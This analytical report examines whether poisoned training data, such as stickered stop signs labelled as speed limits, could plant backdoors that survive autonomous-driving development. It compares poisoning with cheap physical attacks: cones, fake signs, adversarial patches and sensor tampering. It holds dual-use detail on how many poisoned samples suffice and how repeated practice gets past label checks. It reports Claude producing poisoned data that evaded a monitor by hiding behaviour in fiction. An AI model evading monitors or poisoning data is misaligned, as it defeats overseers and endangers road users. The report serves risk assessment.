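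## Whether poisoned data would survive development and testing

Suppose an insider has put several hundred altered frames into a driving company's storage, each showing a stop sign with a yellow sticker and labeled "speed limit". The company will select from its data, relabel some of it, train on distorted copies, mix everything with millions of clean frames and retrain the model many times. In the car, the model works alongside other sensors and software that tracks objects over time. Some of these steps could destroy the backdoor, others hardly affect it, and one or two could strengthen it.

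### Selection, relabelling and augmentation

Poisoned clips would first have to be selected for the training set. *AXE*, for example, kept only 14% of its labelled clips. If a developer kept clips at random at that rate, an attacker who needed 250 poisoned clips in the final set would have to supply about 1,800.

Developers don't select training clips at random. The first few clips of stickered stop signs would probably be selected because they are unusual, but each one makes the next less unusual. An attacker may therefore find it easy to get a few poisoned clips into the training set but hard to get in several hundred of the same kind.

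An attacker may do better if developers select clips by how much the model could learn from them. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023) describes an attack on models that predict where other vehicles will go. The attacker poisons the examples with the largest gradients, roughly those that would change the model most during training. A developer looking for instructive clips might well choose the same ones. The four main driving demonstrations didn't test any form of selection, because the researchers added their examples straight to the training set.

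Relabelling by software is a more serious obstacle for an attacker who relies on false labels. A labelling model that hasn't been poisoned will probably label the stickered sign as a stop sign. If the company uses that label, the frame will train the driving model to recognise stop signs with yellow stickers, the opposite of what the attacker wanted. The false label survives only if the company trusts its human labellers over the software, or if earlier false corrections have already corrupted it.

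Relabelling wouldn't remove a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned examples already have correct labels. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of one on a model trained to drive in a simple racing game by imitating recorded driving. The researchers added a small red square to 5% of the frames in which the recorded driver accelerated, or 2.31% of all frames, and left the recorded actions unchanged. When shown the square, the model accelerated 96% of the time, compared with 31% for an unpoisoned model. The result may not carry over to production cars, because the game has only five possible actions and the researchers inserted the square by computer.

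Software can also screen data for anything suspicious, but an attacker who can practise against the screen may learn to get past it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned but pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. After repeated practice against the monitor, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. Labelled camera frames have no obvious equivalent of fiction, but practice would probably help an attacker poison driving data too. An engineer at a self-driving company, unlike somebody putting stickers on signs, may be able to run the company's label checks as often as they like.

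The next step is augmentation, which is training on altered copies of each image, such as cropped or recoloured ones, to help the model handle variation. It can destroy poison that depends on exact pixel values. Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025), in *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, added faint patterns to every training image in a German traffic-sign dataset, which cut a classifier's accuracy on clean signs from 99.9% to 10.6%. Training on grey, recoloured and inverted versions of the poisoned images raised it to 96%. This was availability poisoning with no trigger, but the hidden version of Han and colleagues' traffic-cone attack may have the same weakness. That attack depends on exactly how the developer shrinks each image, so a random crop before that step would probably ruin the hidden picture.

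A visible trigger is harder to destroy. Cropping and brightening a picture of a stop sign with a sticker on it produces more pictures of stop signs with stickers. Strong colour changes might teach the model to respond to stickers of any colour, which would make the backdoor easier to set off by accident and therefore easier to find. Attackers can also vary the trigger themselves. The attack in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) uses triggers of different sizes. The paper reports that physical triggers designed for image classifiers had no effect on object detectors, which have to locate an object as well as name it.

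Some developers also augment their data with artificial examples, which can spread the poison. Lazrag, Hammi and colleagues tested this in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks*, using objects made of 3D points, the form in which lidar records its surroundings. They randomly removed half the points from some training examples of one class and kept the labels correct. They trained one classifier directly on this data. For another, they used shapes from a generative model trained on the same data. The table shows how many more objects each classifier missed because of the poisoning, as a share of all test objects.

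| Poisoning rate | Trained directly on the data | Trained on generated shapes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 12% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 17.6% |

Only half of the 600 test objects belonged to the class under attack, so the 17.6% means the classifier missed about 35% of the objects in that class. Lazrag and colleagues conclude that augmentation, which many people expect to clean the data, can amplify poisoning. But their experiment had no trigger, so it can't show that a backdoor would spread in the same way. The shapes also came from computer-aided design models, not a car's lidar. Few attackers could alter 40% of a production dataset, as the experiment did.

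### A share of the data or a number of examples?

The huge amount of clean data in a production dataset protects the developer only if planting a backdoor requires poisoning a certain share of the data, rather than a fixed number of examples.

If a backdoor needs 1% of a dataset of 10 million labelled frames, an annotator would have to mislabel 100,000 of them. At 500 frames a day, this would take 200 working days, even if every frame they received was suitable. If the backdoor needs 300 frames however large the dataset is, they could finish in a day.

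| Labelled frames in the dataset | Work needed to poison 1% | Work needed to poison 300 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 days | Under 1 day |
| 1 million | 20 days | Under 1 day |
| 10 million | 200 days | Under 1 day |
| 100 million | 2,000 days | Under 1 day |

A lone labeller is a plausible attacker if success depends on the number of poisoned examples, but hardly plausible if it depends on their share of the training data. Even 300 frames may take a while to poison, because most frames don't show a stop sign with a sticker. If one frame in 100 did, a labeller who handles 500 frames a day would get five a day and need 60 working days. The distinction between number and share matters less for an engineer, who could alter 100,000 frames with a short program, although colleagues are more likely to notice such a large change.

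The best evidence that the number matters comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. As is common practice, they gave the larger models more text, so the standard datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

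The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough for models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden the effect of dilution, so the researchers also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. The result was similar. In fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, the number of poisoned examples again mattered most when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

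The closest result for images comes from *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), which tested models that learn by matching pictures with captions, not driving models. An attack with 300 poisoned images worked about equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million examples. With 75 images, it worked well up to a million examples but was weaker at 2 and 3 million. So an attacker may need more poisoned images as the dataset grows, but the number would rise much more slowly than the size of the dataset.

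We don't know whether this holds for driving perception. The driving experiments varied the amount of poison in a dataset of fixed size, so the share and the number rose together:

- *CIS-BA* (2025) attacks an object detector, with a person holding an umbrella overhead as the trigger. On one test video, the success rate stopped rising once more than 0.9% of the training examples contained the trigger.
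- The attack on trajectory prediction became more successful as the poisoning rate rose, but the model also got worse on clean data.
- *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* covers simulated drivers that learn from recorded driving and a score for each action. The researchers poisoned 10% of the data by default and tried rates up to 40%. At higher rates the backdoor caused more failures, but the car also drove worse without the trigger.

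In the attack on simulated drivers, even 10% understates how much data the attacker has to add. The researchers also added an equal number of recordings in which other cars almost performed the trigger manoeuvre and the poisoned car drove correctly. These extra recordings reduced the share of tests in which a similar manoeuvre made the car fail from 78–100% to 13% or less.

A better experiment would keep 300 poisoned frames fixed and train the same detector on 10,000, 100,000 and then 10 million clean ones.

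Poisoning even a large share of the data may not be enough to compromise some detectors. *BadDet+* (2026) reports that, on a traffic-sign dataset, existing data-poisoning attacks could not reliably make detectors miss objects unless the attacker also interfered with the training process. An existing attack meant to make detectors report the wrong class worked on only some types of detector, and only when the attacker had poisoned more than half the data.

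This is hard to reconcile with *BadNets*, in which poisoned data alone made a detector misread 90% of stickered stop signs. The position of the trigger may explain part of the difference, because the *BadDet+* tests placed it at random. In the picture-and-caption experiments, an attacker with few poisoned images did better by always putting the trigger in the same place. A vandal can put a sticker on the same part of every stop sign, but the sign will appear in a different part of each frame. If hiding objects requires interfering with training, as *BadDet+* claims, an engineer who can edit the training code could do it, but a labeller could not.

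Classifiers are easier to poison, though their vulnerability also varies. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023), poisoning 50 of 50,000 images gave the attack a 91.8% success rate on a standard dataset of tiny images, but three common defences cut this to 19–27%. On traffic signs, *PiDAn* (2022) reports that a detection method reliably found the poison when it exceeded 10%. At 5%, the poison could escape detection, but the attack's success rate fell to 80%.

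### When clean data helps the attacker

Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) first trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. They then trained it on 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label "7", along with correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. When they added the patch to a 5, 6, 8 or 9, the network classified it as a 7 only 9.8% of the time.

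They then added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4, and the figure rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%. Before they added the clean images, every 0 to 4 in this round of training had both a patch and the label "7", so the network could link the label to either the patch or the digit's shape. The clean 0s to 4s had the same shapes without that label, which left the patch as the feature that predicted it.

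The effect was stronger in a language model. The researchers had a model that always answered in German write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. When they fine-tuned another copy of the model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, it answered in German 72% of the time when the user was called Michael. The researchers offer this simplified formula for how much of the planted behaviour a model shows when the trigger is present:

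$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$

Here $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples, $n_c$ is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent the model's tendency to stay as it was. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an *L* of about 3%, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. *L* can't exceed $1/(1 + c/n_p)$ however much clean data the developer adds, so the limit depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

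The formula leaves out an effect that could matter in a very large dataset. Models train on small batches of examples, and Clarke and colleagues found that more clean data weakened the backdoor again once batches averaged less than one poisoned example. With 300 poisoned frames among 10 million, a batch would need about 33,000 frames to average one poisoned frame. But this can't be a general limit, because Souly and colleagues' largest models learned a backdoor from about one poisoned document per billion tokens.

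Clarke and colleagues had to add contrasting examples, but an attacker who poisons a few hundred stickered stop signs doesn't need to, because a driving dataset is already full of plain stop signs labelled "stop sign". Testing a vendor's batch by training a model on that batch alone is therefore risky, since the poison might have an effect only after the developer mixes the batch with the rest of the data.

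But the jump to 60.5% is less relevant to a stop-sign backdoor than it seems, because the clean data mainly helped the backdoor spread to unpoisoned digits. The network almost always classified a patched digit from 0 to 4 as a 7, with or without the clean data. Those are the digits the researchers had poisoned, so they are the closest equivalent to a stickered stop sign. The other experiments used two small language models, and the researchers didn't test training a large model from scratch.

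### Retraining and distillation

A backdoor can return in each new version if the company trains from scratch on a dataset that still contains the poisoned frames. If the company instead continues training the old model on new data, the backdoor may gradually fade.

Souly and colleagues gave a language model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then trained it on clean text for at least another 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly became less reliable. The speed of this decline depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the training data, but they couldn't find a rule from only three examples. A driving company's updates over several months might remove more of the backdoor, especially if the updates include stickered signs with correct labels.

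The training method also matters, and a labeller has no control over it. In Clarke and colleagues' German experiment, one language model learned the backdoor and then lost it as training continued in most of the runs that updated all its parameters. When the researchers used a simpler method of adjusting the parameters, the model never learned the backdoor.

At Waymo, a backdoor in a teacher model would also have to pass to the student model that runs in the car. The student will probably copy the mistake if it learns from the teacher's outputs on frames that include stickered stop signs, but it has little opportunity to do so without such frames. In the German experiment, the model learned the behavior from lists that contained no German words, but this kind of transfer requires the teacher and student to start with the same parameters. It is unlikely at Waymo because the students are smaller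 than their teachers.

### Other sensors and other frames

Combining sensors, known as fusion, helps most when the backdoor affects only one of them. *BadFusion* (2024) describes attacks on models that locate objects using both camera images and lidar. Existing image triggers were ineffective because only scattered, inconsistent parts of them remained after fusion. The researchers then designed a trigger for fusion that made objects disappear or changed their apparent size.

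Fusion as a defense also relies on nobody attacking all the sensors at once. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao et al., 2021) presents a 3D-printed object designed to escape detection by both sensors. This was a runtime attack rather than data poisoning, but an object that both sensors pick up could serve as a trigger if the attacker had poisoned the training data for both.

Sensor fusion probably protects better against a missed pedestrian than against a misread sign. Lidar can detect a sign beside the road, but the car relies mainly on its cameras to read it, so the car's map is a better safeguard against a misreading.

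Cars also compare what they see over time. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) notes that Waymo's robotaxis, Baidu's Apollo and NVIDIA's DRIVE track objects over several frames. Whether this defeats a backdoor depends on how many correct frames the software needs. The table assumes that a car films a stickered sign in ten frames and that the software has the same chance of misreading the sign in each frame, regardless of the other frames. The two error rates come from Liao and colleagues' road photographs and from *BadNets*.

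| Attack success rate in one frame | Chance that at least 6 of 10 frames are wrong | Chance that all 10 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 56% | 0.4% |
| 90.3% | Over 99% | 36% |

Even the stronger backdoor usually fails if a single correct frame is enough to make the car stop, but tracking hardly helps if the car follows the majority of frames. Real frames aren't independent because consecutive ones look much the same, so ten errors in a row are more likely than the table shows. But some commercial cars remember a sign once they have detected it, which makes a single correct frame more useful.

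A backdoor that does affect the driving may still cause little harm if it is triggered at the wrong moment. In one test, Kalra and colleagues limited themselves to showing the red square 100 times. Showing it at random moments lowered the model's average score from 833 to 795, while showing it only when the model's outputs strongly favored an action other than accelerating lowered the score to −4,732. They needed to see those outputs to choose the moments, and somebody standing beside the road couldn't see them.

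### Release tests and whole vehicles

Without the red square in view, Kalra and colleagues' poisoned model scored 839, almost the same as the 841 of an unpoisoned one. In the simulated attack that used other cars' movements as the trigger, the poisoned driving model finished every easy route when the trigger was absent, but it failed on 33% of the hardest routes, compared with 18% for the unpoisoned model. A developer who compared versions on difficult roads would probably investigate an increase that large, even without suspecting poisoning.

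Researchers rarely test whether an error in a model makes a vehicle crash. For *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) looked for attacks that had made the whole vehicle fail, such as by colliding or leaving the lane. Their search returned 9,748 papers, most of them irrelevant. They read 50 in full and kept 21, 18 on cars and three on drones. They rejected papers that only tested an attack on a dataset or that reported the model's errors but not what the vehicle did.

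Most of the 21 papers used a simulator. The researchers classified three as training-time attacks, but one of these altered a finished model's parameters and its input images. Of the other two, one poisoned a controller for driving in congested traffic, and the other poisoned a steering model so that it turned off the road when a certain image appeared on a billboard. The count is incomplete because the search ended in January 2024 and left out many publication venues. The list also omits Han and colleagues' test on research vehicles.

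A high success rate on a dataset may not carry over to a car. One of the 21 papers found that existing runtime attacks could make a model miss an object but often failed to affect the vehicle, because their designers had ignored details such as how hard the car can brake and where its cameras are. When the researchers took these details into account, the success rate rose by about 70%. An engineer at the carmaker could look up these details, while an outsider might have to buy the same model of car and measure them.

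## Cheaper ways to make a driving system fail

Someone who can't alter the training data can still make a car fail, often with items from a hardware shop. An attacker who can get the result they want with a traffic cone has little reason to bribe a labeller to poison the data. The table ranks four kinds of attack roughly by the skill and money they require, from least to most.

| Attack | What it takes | Likely effect | Main limitation |
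|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking or damaging the car | A cone, eggs or a lighter | The car stops or goes out of service | Affects one car at a time and rarely makes it drive dangerously |
| Removing, covering or adding a sign | Hand tools | The car misses a real sign or obeys a false one | Misleads human drivers too, so somebody soon reports it |
| Adversarial patches | A printer and some knowledge of machine learning | A sign disappears or a false one appears | Often fails on a system the attacker hasn't studied |
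| Interfering with sensors | Anything from tape to a projector | The car misjudges distances or sees false obstacles | May need contact with the car or special equipment |

The order isn't strict. For example, putting a strip of tape over a sensor takes less effort than making a computed patch, although someone first had to work out which tape to use and where to put it.

### Cones, eggs and fire

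In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco who opposed the expansion of Waymo and Cruise immobilised the companies' driverless cars by putting traffic cones on the bonnets. A car would stop until somebody removed the cone. The protesters needed no knowledge of machine learning. They were exploiting a sensible design choice, because a car that can't make sense of its surroundings should usually stop.

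Police in Denver say one man threw eggs at Waymo's cars about 30 times in the autumn of 2026. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that the incidents began in September, when Waymo started offering rides there, and that the man also blocked cars with his Toyota and with traffic cones. There are photos and video of him, and police identified the Toyota, but the district attorney's office said it didn't believe he had committed a crime, because there was no damage. Officials were still looking into it in early December. Waymo disagrees, since it has to take the cars out of service and pay up to $2,000 to clean them. At that price, 30 cleanings would cost $60,000, far more than the eggs cost.

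Stumpf mentions people smashing, tearing apart or crashing into Waymo cars during a street takeover, and people setting others on fire, including during protests in Los Angeles in 2025.

For someone who wants to cost a robotaxi company money or get it into the news, few methods work better than these. They work whatever software the car runs, and the attacker sees the result at once. But they affect only nearby cars, while Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week. They also mostly make a car stop, as it is designed to do when something is wrong. A stopped car can strand a passenger or hold up an ambulance, but putting a cone on the bonnet won't make the car drive through a junction when it should stop.

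### Missing and false signs

Somebody who wants a car to drive through a junction without stopping could unscrew the stop sign or put a bag over it. A car with a detailed map might still stop, but a driver-assistance system that relies on its cameras probably wouldn't.

A false sign is just as easy to put up and may be harder for a car to reject. The developer can't program its cars to ignore every sign missing from the map, because road crews often put up temporary ones. A convincing fake stop sign on a fast road could therefore make a car brake when the driver behind doesn't expect it.

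These tricks affect human drivers as well as automated cars. A missing stop sign endangers everyone who uses the junction, and residents are likely to complain about it within days. An attacker who wants only one company's cars to fail needs something their software responds to but people don't notice.

### Tencent's road stickers and Tesla's reply

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by the Chinese technology company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, describes tests on a Tesla Model S with software from 2018. The researchers first tried to make Autopilot miss a lane line by sticking patches around it. This worked, but they expected a driver to notice even the smallest effective patches. They suspected that Autopilot was good at finding lanes because Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly hidden lines.

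So they tried the opposite, testing whether the car would detect a lane where there wasn't one. Adding three tiny squares to a camera image was enough. They then put a few small stickers on a real road, in the middle of an intersection. The car, which was using Tesla's lane-keeping mode, Autosteer, detected the stickers as a continuation of its lane and followed them into the oncoming lane. *Too Good to Be Safe* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2021), a peer-reviewed paper, later followed up the lane test.

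The stickers were cheap, but the research behind them relied on breaking into the car's driving computer, which let Tencent Keen Security Lab feed the neural network altered pictures and read its outputs. The lab also used this access to steer the car with a wireless gamepad, and an attacker who can do that doesn't need stickers or a backdoor. Tesla replied that it had fixed the main weakness behind the gamepad attack in 2017 and again in 2018, before the lab reported it. Someone who copied the stickers, though, wouldn't have needed to break into anything.

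Tesla didn't dispute that the car had followed the stickers, but it called the attack "not a real-world concern" because a driver can easily override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. *You Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground* (Schrader, 2019) points out that Tencent was also working on self-driving technology, so Tesla had some reason to be suspicious of the source.

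This reply is only partly reassuring even for a supervised car, because a driver in the middle of an intersection has only a moment to react. It doesn't work if nobody is in the driver's seat, so a robotaxi company would have to show that the car itself would notice the mistake. Waymo could give a better answer than Tesla could in 2019, because a map that records the direction of each lane would contradict the stickers. The Tencent researchers found that the Tesla's driving decision depended only on what its cameras recognised as a lane, and they similarly argued that the car should ignore a lane leading into oncoming traffic. Their test doesn't show how a current Tesla would behave, because the software they tested is more than eight years old.

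### Thirty tests on cars people can buy

The Tencent test involved one car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large test of adversarial patches on several commercial models. The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the four are among these five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

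Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks that hide a traffic sign from a detector. Each had already worked on models other than the one used to create it. An attacker who doesn't know what software a car runs has to rely on this kind of transfer. None of the original teams had released their code, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted those teams.

The researchers computed each patch on two public detectors of different designs. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed-limit signs (one could do both), which made five pairs of car and sign. Three attacks, two detectors and five pairs gave 30 combinations. They drove past each patched sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park in bright afternoon sun. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

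The attacks worked in two of the 30 combinations, or 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers.

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper | Combinations in which it fooled a commercial car |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

FTE, the attack with the best published record, did worst, although its designers had reported fooling an unnamed commercial car with it. This is another reason to doubt that success rates on academic models carry over to production systems, for backdoors as well as patches.

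The two successful attacks both hid a stop sign from the same car, and both worked in all three runs. That car was easier to fool than the academic models, at least with those two patches. Wang and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms or been slow to adopt newer designs. They reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

The average of 6.67% applies to an attacker who picks one patch without testing it. An attacker could instead rent the car and test several patches first. Wang and colleagues needed just over two hours per car to test 14 signs, 12 of them patched, so an attacker could try a dozen designs in an afternoon. Someone who did this with all four cars would have found that one was vulnerable and learned which patch to use on it.

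Three runs per combination are too few to estimate a patch's success rate precisely. A patch that works all three times could have a true success rate as low as about 37%, and one that fails all three times could have a rate as high as about 63% (each at 95% confidence). The researchers think further runs would give the same results, because the car has several chances to see the sign on each approach.

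They also estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This looks too high, because they added up the sales of all five brands, although they tested only four, and treated one model as representative of everything its maker sells. If Toyota was the untested brand, the share falls to about 19%.

The test also measured only whether the sign appeared on the car's display, so it shows that a patch can disable a warning to the driver but not that a car will drive itself through a stop sign. Wang and colleagues didn't test any robotaxis.

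### Why inventing a sign is easier than hiding one

The researchers suspected that the low success rate was partly due to how cars store signs in memory. To check, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign, waited up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds and cleared it only after passing the place where it had stood. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within three seconds.

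Sign memory makes hiding a sign much harder, because the attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If the car sees it once, it remembers it. Inventing a sign becomes easier for the same reason, because the attack has to succeed only once. Suppose there are *k* independent moments, and the attack succeeds at each with probability *p*. Then:

$P(\text{hide}) = p^k \qquad P(\text{invent}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$

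With ten moments, the difference is large:

| Success at each moment | Hiding a real sign | Inventing a false one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | Almost 100% |

An attack that works 90% of the time would hide a sign on only about 35% of approaches, while a false sign that fools the car 10% of the time would succeed on 65% of them.

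Wang and colleagues use a version of the first formula that allows the success rate to change as the car gets closer. They divide the approach into *n* equal stretches and calculate:

$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (f_i)^{d/(nvt)}$

SysHA is the chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach, and $f_i$ is the success rate in stretch *i*. The car can detect the sign over a distance *d*, travels at speed *v*, and must detect the sign for a time *t* to store it in memory. The car therefore has *d*/(*vt*) chances to detect the sign, and a faster car has fewer.

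They applied this to the three hiding attacks under conditions that favour the attacker, who now has full knowledge of an academic detector. On average, RP2 fooled the detector in 56.8% of frames but had only a 6.6% chance of hiding the sign for a whole approach. For SIB, the figures were 87.1% and 45.1%, and for FTE they were 47.5% and 5.2%. FTE worked on most frames when the car was within 10 metres of the sign, but on only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, where the car would have a clear view.

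The SIB team had also designed an attack that makes the detector see a stop sign that isn't there. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the calculated success rate was 87.6%, about twice that of the team's hiding attack. On unfamiliar models it was 64.2%, against 12.4% for hiding. A false sign also doesn't need much refinement. In another test with full knowledge, a design meant to fool the detector at more distances raised the success rate per frame by 22 points, but raised the share of approaches on which the attack worked only from 98.2% to 100%.

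Sign memory probably explains only part of why the attacks did poorly on real cars. The one car without it resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the one that was fooled twice did remember stop signs. This comparison is imperfect, because an attack may have counted as a failure if the sign appeared on the display even briefly. Still, differences between the cars' detectors may matter at least as much as sign memory.

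The slow speed may also have made the attacks look weaker. If a car can detect a sign from 30 metres away and needs one second to remember it, it has about 13 chances to do so at 5 mph but only about two at 30 mph. If the attack has a 90% success rate at each moment, the formula gives a 24% chance of hiding the sign at 5 mph and a 79% chance at 30 mph.

Like consecutive frames, the moments aren't really independent either. This makes it easier for an attacker to hide a sign and harder to make the system see one that isn't there, so the true gap between the two attacks is probably smaller than in the table.

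The yellow sticker in the *BadNets* backdoor instead makes the car read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Wang and colleagues didn't test this kind of error, but they explain that if a car keeps the first sign it detects at a given place, the attack has to work when the sign is still far away. If a later reading replaces an earlier one, the last reading before the car reaches the sign could matter most.

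### Interfering with the sensors

Attacks on sensors used to call for lasers or custom electronics. Several recent ones need much less.

Researchers at the University of Florida and two Japanese universities attacked stereo cameras, which judge distance by comparing the views from two lenses. The software has to find the same point in both images, and identical stripes make it easy to match the wrong points. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the researchers projected a pattern like a checkerboard onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger automatic braking. Even a small pattern can cause this if it is in the right place. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional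 algorithms and AI models, so it doesn't depend on one company's training data.

An ordinary striped fence can cause the same error, so developers have a reason to fix the weakness even if they think attacks are unlikely. The researchers have already designed defences for both kinds of software.

Other attacks alter the sensor. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, describes work from Munich in which an attacker sticks a particular kind of tape over a car's camera or lidar. He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, use scratches on a camera lens to change how far away things appear. Both attacks affect only the tampered car. Laskov points out that the owner of a private car might not notice the tape for some time. A robotaxi company that regularly cleans and inspects its fleet would probably notice it sooner.

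An attacker can also change what a car's sensors pick up without tampering with the car. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) deceive lidar with mirrors, which are cheaper than the custom-made objects used in earlier work. Some vehicles use thermal cameras to help detect people in fog or darkness. These cameras have weaknesses that a heat source beside the road, possibly a natural one, can trigger, according to heise online's *Study*.

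More sensors don't automatically solve the problem. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars, simulates an attack on the step where the car merges its sensor data, using infrared interference and false lidar signals together. It warns that attackers can exploit the redundancy meant to make a car safe. But the attacker has to deceive both sensors at the right moment, which is much harder than putting tape on one of them, and a simulation can't show how often this would work in traffic.

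### When simple methods beat clever ones

The best-developed argument that attackers should prefer simple methods comes from *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a military study by the US research organisation RAND. It considers a hypothetical enemy trying to hide a valuable target from American surveillance, which uses AI to search aerial photographs, radar images and intercepted communications. The researchers conclude that computed attacks meant to hide things are hard to design and use, and that simpler techniques are often cheaper, more practical and more effective.

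In one experiment, researchers put printed patches on a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. Digital versions of the patches had cut detection to nearly zero. The printed ones confused the detectors at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Even a patch that worked on 99% of frames would leave the Jeep visible about once every 3.3 seconds of video, often enough for software to track it. Someone trying to hide a stop sign from a car that remembers the signs it has detected faces the same difficulty.

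Crude methods outperformed sophisticated computed attacks most clearly on audio. A program that identifies speakers was right 82% of the time on unaltered recordings. A computed attack reduced its accuracy to 70%, adding ordinary static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the sampling rate by 10% reduced it to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the computed attack's designers meant it to fool software that transcribes speech, not software that identifies speakers.

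Crude methods have their own weaknesses. When the researchers simulated placing metal reflectors on vehicles, which produce bright spots on radar images, the detector's score fell from 57% to 32%. But the bright spots would attract attention, and retraining on such images brought the score back to 56%. A driving company could similarly respond to a known patch or kind of vandalism by adding examples to its training data.

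The military setting limits how much of this applies to cars. A surveillance aircraft may be many miles from its target, and the enemy can't choose the viewing angle. A car passes within a few metres of a stop sign, from a predictable direction, so the problem of scale mostly disappears. The researchers also studied only how to hide objects and left decoys for later work. For cars, the Tencent stickers and the tests of sign memory suggest that making the system detect something that isn't there is easier than hiding a real object.

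RAND's researchers, who didn't study poisoning, mostly set aside attackers who alter data inside the American network, partly because anyone with that access could also do something more destructive. Raff and colleagues make the same point about insiders who poison data.

A real crash has also been cited as evidence that several sensors can fail together. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The system reclassified her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before impact, and each time it discarded the record of her movements, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Nobody attacked the car, but an attacker wouldn't have had to hide a pedestrian from that system, because making it repeatedly change its classification might have been enough. Uber later changed the software to keep the earlier positions.

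### Do cheap attacks make poisoning pointless?

Sceptics argue that few people would poison a dataset if an easier attack did the same harm. They are plainly right about disruption, because a traffic cone stops a robotaxi more easily than any backdoor does. They are also mostly right about unexpected braking, because a fake stop sign, a printed poster or a striped pattern might cause it, and none of them requires access to a developer's data.

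Their argument is weaker for an attacker who wants a car to miss something that is there. Removing the sign endangers everyone and soon gets noticed. A patch leaves the sign readable to people, but only two of the 30 combinations that Wang and colleagues tried hid it from the car. Because patches work so poorly, crude methods look better to most attackers. But an attacker who wants one company's cars to ignore an ordinary-looking stop sign can't use a crude method, and so has more reason to want a backdoor when patches work poorly.

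An attacker who plants a backdoor has trained the model to respond to the trigger, so they avoid the guesswork that makes most adversarial patches fail. They can also include training examples of the trigger at several distances and in different light, which should make it work more consistently as the car approaches.

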